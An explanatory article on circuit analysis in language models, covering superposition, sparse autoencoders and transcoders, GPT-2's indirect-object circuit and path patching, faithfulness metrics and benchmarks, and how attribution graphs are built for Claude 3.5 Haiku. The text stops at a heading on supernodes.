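# Circuit analysis in language models: tracing how features combine to produce behaviour

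## What a circuit is and what circuit tracing tries to recover

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs internally. Developers design the training process, but training sets the model's numerical weights, so a company can release a language model that answers questions well without knowing how it arrives at the answers. Circuit analysis breaks the model into parts with recognisable roles and works out which parts affect which others. The result is usually a diagram of how the model produces a single behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form or finishing a rhyme.

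### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

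Two kinds of layer alternate. In an attention layer, several attention heads move information between positions: one head might copy something about "grass" to the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin its answer. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes the information at each position separately, using a bank of neurons that is typically four times as wide as the stream. Neither kind of layer overwrites the stream. If x is the stream at one position, a pair of layers does this:

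x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, the model selects a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

The additions matter for tracing how layers connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer writes stays there for any later layer to read, unless a layer in between removes it. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight", which describes how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote, even across dozens of layers. The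 shortest route skips the layers and runs from a token's first vector straight to the logits, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

An attention head also does two separable jobs. Its attention pattern determines how much each position draws from each earlier one, and a separate set of weights determines what the head copies. Researchers can therefore explain what a head moved without explaining why it attended where it did, and many later studies do this.

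### Neurons, superposition and features

Neurons are hard to use as the units of a circuit diagram because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron as much as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bonnets, so it isn't responding to some subtle resemblance between them. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read them separately.

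The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Olah and colleagues described an example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a neuron for cars that responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This uses fewer neurons, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more than n concepts by giving each one its own direction, though the concepts then interfere slightly with each other.

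Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of invented features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were often active, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, and the ReLU filtered out some of the interference. A version without the ReLU never did this. Because the researchers chose the true features themselves, they could check how the network stored each one, but the result may not carry over to large language models. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether the hypothesis is true of those models or merely useful,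 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers.

If concepts are directions, the task is to find more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce the model's activity at a chosen point while keeping only a few hidden units active at a time. Each hidden unit serves as a feature, ideally one that responds to a single recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

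A transcoder has the same build and a different target: it takes in what an MLP layer takes in and has to give what the layer gives out. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z lists how active each feature is, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned to this design because an autoencoder's features are awkward to connect. Each is a blend of very many neurons, so following one feature through an MLP layer to another means accounting for all those neurons and the nonlinear response of each. A transcoder stands in for the whole layer, and the step from feature to feature becomes direct. The change seems to cost nothing in readability. Rating features without knowing their origin, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of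 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

Both tools lose some of the information in the model's activity. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced part of GPT-4's activity, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Circuit researchers usually keep the missing part as error nodes, which they cannot interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for going back to neurons.

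### Two features for "green"

Suppose a researcher has the full list of features active on the question about grass. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) examines two of them. Both respond most strongly to passages of computer code about the colour green, both directly promote tokens related to green, and both fire on the same token of the prompt, in similar middle layers. By the usual standards they would get the same label, but suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged.

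The two features have different effects because they connect to different features. The one that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The one that had no effect feeds features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character strings that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

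So the list of active features includes one that looks like part of the explanation but, for this question, has no detectable effect on the answer. One example can't show how often this happens. The same researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features, with only one in each group affecting the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 using descriptions based on the texts that activate each feature. Adding each feature's downstream connections improved the score to 0.381. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the sample is small, but 0.457 is close to guessing, and such descriptions are still the standard way of labelling features. In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath make the general point that knowing what a model represents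 is not enough to explain how it does things, and that one also has to describe the computations built on those representations.

### One prompt, one task or every connection

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for a subgraph of a network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the network's weights. Their circuits often had fewer than a dozen features. In language models, researchers use the word for at least three different kinds of work, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

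The most modest goal is to explain one output on one prompt, which is what circuit tracing does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen token (a later section gives the formulas with a worked example). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call such graphs "execution traces" in the five-organisation review. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

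To explain how a model performs a whole task, researchers look for the parts that matter across a set of prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features in the circuit detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the inserted clause and help carry that information past it, and a last group promotes the matching verb form. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat favours the features, because their circuit also included error nodes, each of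 which can carry a lot of information. The weakness of task circuits is that they are averaged over many prompts. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average over a task but badly on individual prompts.

The most ambitious aim is to describe the connections between features independently of any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays inactive on other prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active. With transcoders, the contribution of one feature to a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activity, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a number fixed by training. That number measures how well the direction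 the earlier feature writes matches the direction the later feature reads. In principle, calculating it for every pair of features would give a complete map of the model's connections. Ameisen and colleagues found these "global weights" often harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts, because interference between features adds many connections that mean little, but they did use them to work out how a model adds small numbers.

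### Decompose, describe, connect, test

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. For circuits, it helps to treat connecting the parts as a separate step. A researcher chooses units, works out what each responds to or promotes, estimates which units influence which others, and then tests the resulting explanation on the model.

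Describing what a feature represents is the easiest step to get wrong. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. People are good at finding patterns, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this procedure often produces plausible labels even for arbitrary directions. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. They have a related weakness, because they can succeed on activity that has no effect on the output. In both cases the evidence is a correlation, like the one between the hex-code feature and green.

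Hence the need for interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the running model and watches what follows. Marks and colleagues give a simple case. The prompt "The teacher" calls for "is" and "The teachers" for "are". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The researcher runs the model on the plural prompt and records the value of one component, then runs it on the singular prompt with that recorded value put in place of the component's own. The effect of the component is the change in m:

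effect = m(singular prompt, with the plural value put in) − m(singular prompt)

A large effect means that the component strongly influences the choice of verb on this pair of prompts. Each test requires running the model again, which is too slow for very large numbers of features. Researchers therefore commonly use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then test the important ones directly.

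Interventions have limits too. A swap tests only what differs between the two prompts (here, the number of teachers), not what they share, such as the fact that a verb should come next. A strong change can also push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, where it may behave oddly for unrelated reasons.

Circuit tracing results also need testing because the graphs describe a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLP layers. Even after researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt, it may produce the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of match between the two mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat every graph as a hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They settle their labels and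 groupings of features before intervening in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

### From vision models to language models

Circuit analysis began with image models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues found small circuits in InceptionV1 by reading its weights directly, including one that builds curve detectors from simpler curve and line detectors. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and said they had had much less success with MLP layers. Superposition was a possible explanation for this difficulty, and sparse autoencoders partly got around it. In 2024 Marks and colleagues built circuits out of autoencoder features, and Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing and applied it to an 18-layer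 research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Several other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models, and the OpenMOSS team has extended it to attention, which the original method left out. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate circuit graphs, now offers the extended version for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

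## How GPT-2 works out who received the drink

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In the last clause, John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The circuit they found has become the most studied in any language model, and researchers still use it to test new methods.

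Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 preferred the correct name on 99.3% of the prompts. They argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

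### From the repeated name to the answer

The process begins at the second "John", where three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Four induction heads, a type that normally helps a model continue repeated sequences, supply the same signal by a longer route. They depend on two previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". This lets the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". In other contexts they would promote "went" as the next word, but here the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

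Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then carry the signal to the last word of the prompt, "to". There they change the queries of three later heads, called name mover heads. A query is the vector that determines which positions a head draws from. As a result, the name mover heads attend less to "John" and give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. They copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

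The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The term t is 1 for the correct name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both reversed, the measured logit difference fell to −3.16, so "John" now scored higher than "Mary" by nearly as much as "Mary" had led before.

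Two other heads, called negative name mover heads, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the training penalty for confident mistakes. When they removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight of these backup name mover heads and suggested, without testing the idea, that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Because of this redundancy, a researcher who removes a component and sees little change can't conclude that the component was unused.

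### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits. Swapping a head's output for its value on another prompt, as in the "teacher" and "teachers" example, shows the head's total effect, including its effects through other heads. To build a diagram, they needed to know which heads directly affect which others, so they developed path patching to find out.

The method compares an original prompt with a new one from the same template that has three unrelated names, so that no name is the correct answer. To test whether a head h directly affects a receiver r, such as the query of a name mover head, the researcher does the following:

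1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Return to the original prompt and give h its saved output from the new prompt, while holding all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Run the model in this state, letting the MLP layers recompute. The change in h can now reach r only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, since the other heads can't respond.
4. Record the value that r would take.
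5. Run the original prompt again with r set to that value and everything after it computed normally, then measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver, which identified the name movers and the negative heads. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Going back one more step, they found the duplicate token and induction heads.

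Path patching treats MLP layers as part of the connections between attention heads, so the circuit does not explain what these layers do. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on processing that the circuit does not describe.

### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed each head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. This erases information about which name is repeated but keeps what those prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit, and C \ K the circuit with a set of heads K removed.

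**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. If a model has two redundant mechanisms and the circuit contains only one, removing that one disables the circuit but not the model. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

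**Minimality** requires that for every head v there is a set of heads K such that removing both v and K gives a very different result from removing K alone, so that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Every head passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But tests that removed heads at random or by class showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, so anyone comparing the two on faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

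Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make GPT-2 fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

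### Automating the search

Finding a circuit this way takes a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the task, the prompts and the units. ACDC then starts at the output and moves backwards, trying to delete each connection by replacing what it carries with activity from a different prompt. Let G be the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without that connection. ACDC deletes the connection permanently if

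D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D (the KL divergence) measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, and τ sets how much extra error to accept. For GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and human researchers had already found all 68. On IOI it recovered many of the known heads but tended to miss the negative ones, which only turned up at very small values of τ.

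ACDC finds the parts of the circuit but doesn't explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining them still largely requires people. IOI is now a poor test of whether AI agents can take over that work, because GPT-5 can describe the main parts of the circuit from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

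### The score depends on what replaces the missing parts

ACDC and its successors select circuits by a faithfulness score, which depends on how it is calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two removed components in the same way. They then retested the IOI circuit. Its score changed when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, or swapped in activity from another prompt instead of an average. The order of the arithmetic also affected the score, since averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a higher figure than taking a percentage of the averages. Depending on the combination of methods, the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. The original 87% was also an average over very uneven results, and on many individual prompts the circuit's output was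 far from the model's.

A toy transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single removal method is correct. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Swapping in activity from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the activity to zero destroys it, so the connection looks essential. For IOI, a circuit tested with zeros has to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while a circuit tested with averages only has to choose the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the removal method partly defines the task.

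The size of the circuit depends on such choices too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. On its measure, three heads are enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, while no two heads score above 0.466. This result is compatible with the 26-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues built to include backups and other heads that matter only when the model is damaged.

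Two papers from 2026 show that a circuit can score highly despite serious omissions. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the rare prompts on which GPT-2 chooses the wrong name. When averages replaced the heads outside the published IOI circuit, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. On the rest of the error prompts, the circuit chose the right name. In a separate test, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct answers.

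Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. They attribute this partly to replacing signals, which makes the remaining components work in unusual conditions. Restoring selected original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 chosen cases. But their own measure also involves replaced activity, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem.

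### Where circuit-finding methods stand

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark at least makes methods comparable, because it fixes the prompts and the replacements. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, cover IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

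where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything removed. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and report two figures. One is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards finding parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards matching the model, including parts that hurt its performance. For this second figure, 0 is best.

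A version of edge attribution patching did best on average. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and this version combines gradients from several points between the two prompts. On IOI in GPT-2, it scored 0.03 on the second measure, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Methods that selected whole components did much worse, scoring 0.27 at best, probably because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections.

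*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in a competition later that year improved on some of these results by combining several methods and by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. The best score on IOI in GPT-2 stayed at 0.02, which Mueller and colleagues had already reached with a much slower method that tests each connection exactly, so that task has little room left for improvement. On the hardest science questions, the best score for Llama was still 0.18. No method scored best on both measures. Given the findings on errors and removal methods, a near-perfect score shows that a circuit reproduces one contrast under one kind of replacement, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism.

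### From heads to features

Even a correct circuit of heads leaves much unexplained, because one head can do several things. Each S-inhibition head is a single node in the diagram, though these heads carry information about both a name and a position. The induction heads do a different job here from the one they were named for. Marks and colleagues argued that such units are too coarse for many practical uses, and built the sparse feature circuits described earlier, whose nodes are autoencoder features.

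They tested the practical value of finer units by removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Using activity from Pythia-70M, they trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and largely did. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of the 55 promoted words associated with women, for example. They switched these features off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

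| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same skewed data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Agreement with gender should be about 50%, which is chance. The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although the researchers repaired it without using any. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. However, people can easily recognise gender in a list of features, and they might miss a less familiar cue.

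Feature circuits also have problems with faithfulness. Marks and colleagues cut their verb-agreement diagram to 86 nodes to keep it readable, and it then accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the method to sentences with temporarily ambiguous grammar and reported faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 would mean the circuit matched the full model. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a specified concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activity, and directions trained specifically to find the concept did best. Transcoder-based graphs also use features as units, but researchers obtain and connect them differently.

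## Building an attribution graph for the capital of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have been trained on so many texts that mention Dallas and Austin together that it goes straight from one to the other. Both routes would produce the same output. Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt as their introductory example of circuit tracing and found evidence that the model uses both routes.

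### Features that write to many layers

In Anthropic's version of circuit tracing, the features come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which replaces all of the model's MLP layers, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces only one. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

Let xₙ be the residual stream at layer n, at one token position. Ameisen and colleagues define the activity of the features at that layer as

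aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

The encoder matrix Eₙ has one row per feature, and multiplying it by xₙ gives each feature a score for how well the stream matches the direction the feature reads. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so very few features are active at once. In the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active on each token.

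The CLT has to reproduce yₙ, the output of the model's own MLP at layer n. Its estimate adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

Each decoder matrix Dₖₙ contains the directions in which the features of layer k write to layer n. A feature can write in different directions at layers 5 and 12, but both contributions are proportional to the same feature activity.

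Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₙ ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The second sum covers every feature i in every layer. dᵢ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activity adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore depends mainly on how many features are active, while the λ‖z‖₁ penalty for ordinary transcoders keeps growing as features become more active. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

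Features are allowed to write to many layers because models often represent the same thing in several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. In the CLT graph, features in the first layer replaced this whole path. This makes graphs much easier to read, but it can hide part of the original model's mechanism. The per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph reaches the right answer by a different mechanism.

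### Freezing the model on one prompt

Putting the CLT's estimates in place of every MLP output gives the replacement model. It is only a rough copy, because small errors at each layer accumulate: even the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model matched the original's next token only about half the time. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens inside it and make three changes:

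- They fix every attention pattern at its recorded value, which leaves the patterns themselves unexplained.
- They fix the normalisation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, and the researchers keep the recorded divisor.
- They add an error term to each MLP estimate, equal to yₙ − ŷₙ on this prompt, and treat it as a constant.

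With the error terms added, every layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the logits match exactly.

The other two changes, fixing the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors, make direct effects linear. In the original model, stronger Texas features could change where the attention heads attend. They could also make the stream larger, which would increase the divisor and weaken everything else in the stream. The effect of Texas would then depend on everything else that was active. With the patterns fixed, each head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, with fixed weights. With the divisors fixed, normalisation is multiplication by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. A feature's input before the threshold is therefore a sum of separate contributions, and doubling the activity of one feature doubles its direct contribution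 to every later one.

The error terms guarantee that the local model matches the original model on this one prompt, because they supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active on two tokens appears as two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

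The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of activity in the source. When no attention head is involved, training fixes this number, as it does for ordinary transcoders.

In the Dallas prompt, information also has to move from "Dallas" to the last token, "is", where the model produces its answer. The virtual weight therefore includes routes through attention heads. On these routes, a head multiplies the source's vector by the head's attention weight on the source's position and by the matrix that determines what the head copies. On a route that stays in the residual stream, the vector arrives unchanged. The virtual weight sums the contributions of all the routes, so it depends partly on the prompt's attention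 patterns.

A single backward pass from the target, the kind of gradient calculation that developers use in training, gives the contributions of all earlier nodes at once, so there is no need to list the routes one by one. The frozen parts count as constants in this calculation.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from three nodes:

| Source | Activity × virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of input |
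|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3.0 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The incoming edges add up to 3.0, the feature's total input. If 3.0 is above the feature's threshold, its activity is also 3.0, and each outgoing edge is 3.0 times its virtual weight. The error node has no activity to multiply, because its vector is already the missing part of an MLP output.

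### From edges to total influence

Texas can affect the answer through "say Austin" and also directly. To continue the invented example, suppose that the output "Austin" takes 0.6 of its input from "say Austin", 0.2 directly from Texas and 0.2 directly from "say a capital". The total influence of Texas on the output is then

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

In the same way, "say a capital" has an influence of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the error node has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

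A real graph can contain thousands of nodes and routes of many different lengths, so Ameisen and colleagues use a matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide each by the total for its target, so that the inputs of every node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. A covers routes of one step. Multiplying A by itself covers routes of two steps, because each entry of A² multiplies the shares along a route and adds up the results for all possible middle nodes. The influence matrix is the sum over routes of every length:

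B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model, so no route can go round in a loop. In the example, the entry for Texas and the output is 0.2 in A and 0.3 in A². It is zero in all higher powers, which gives 0.5 in B. When a graph has several output tokens, the researchers weight each one by its probability.

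Influence is used to rank nodes, and it seems to do this fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn, and influence predicted the size of the effect better than the feature's activity or its direct edge to the output. An influence of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing Texas would halve the logit or the probability of "Austin". Because influence is calculated from absolute values, an edge that suppresses "Austin" counts as much as an equally strong edge that promotes it.

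### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones, up to about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. In the invented example, the edge from Texas to "say Austin" scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge from Texas straight to the output scores 0.2 if the output's influence is set to 1. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

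A year earlier, Dunefsky and colleagues had used a different method to find circuits with transcoders. They started at the feature they wanted to explain and worked backwards, extending a set of paths one step at a time and keeping only the strongest few at each length. Their method can drop a path before reaching its most important part. Influence, by contrast, is calculated over whole paths before anything is removed.

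Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary because they picked them by hand to get graphs that people could read. They also published how different thresholds affect completeness on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error nodes, which include removed nodes, with more influential nodes given more weight.

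| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little. Further cuts lose more, and at the default setting 30% of the weighted input comes from sources that are missing from the graph or unexplained. Other researchers have chosen different settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. Two published graphs of the same prompt can therefore differ in size just because their settings differ.

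### Grouping features into supernodes

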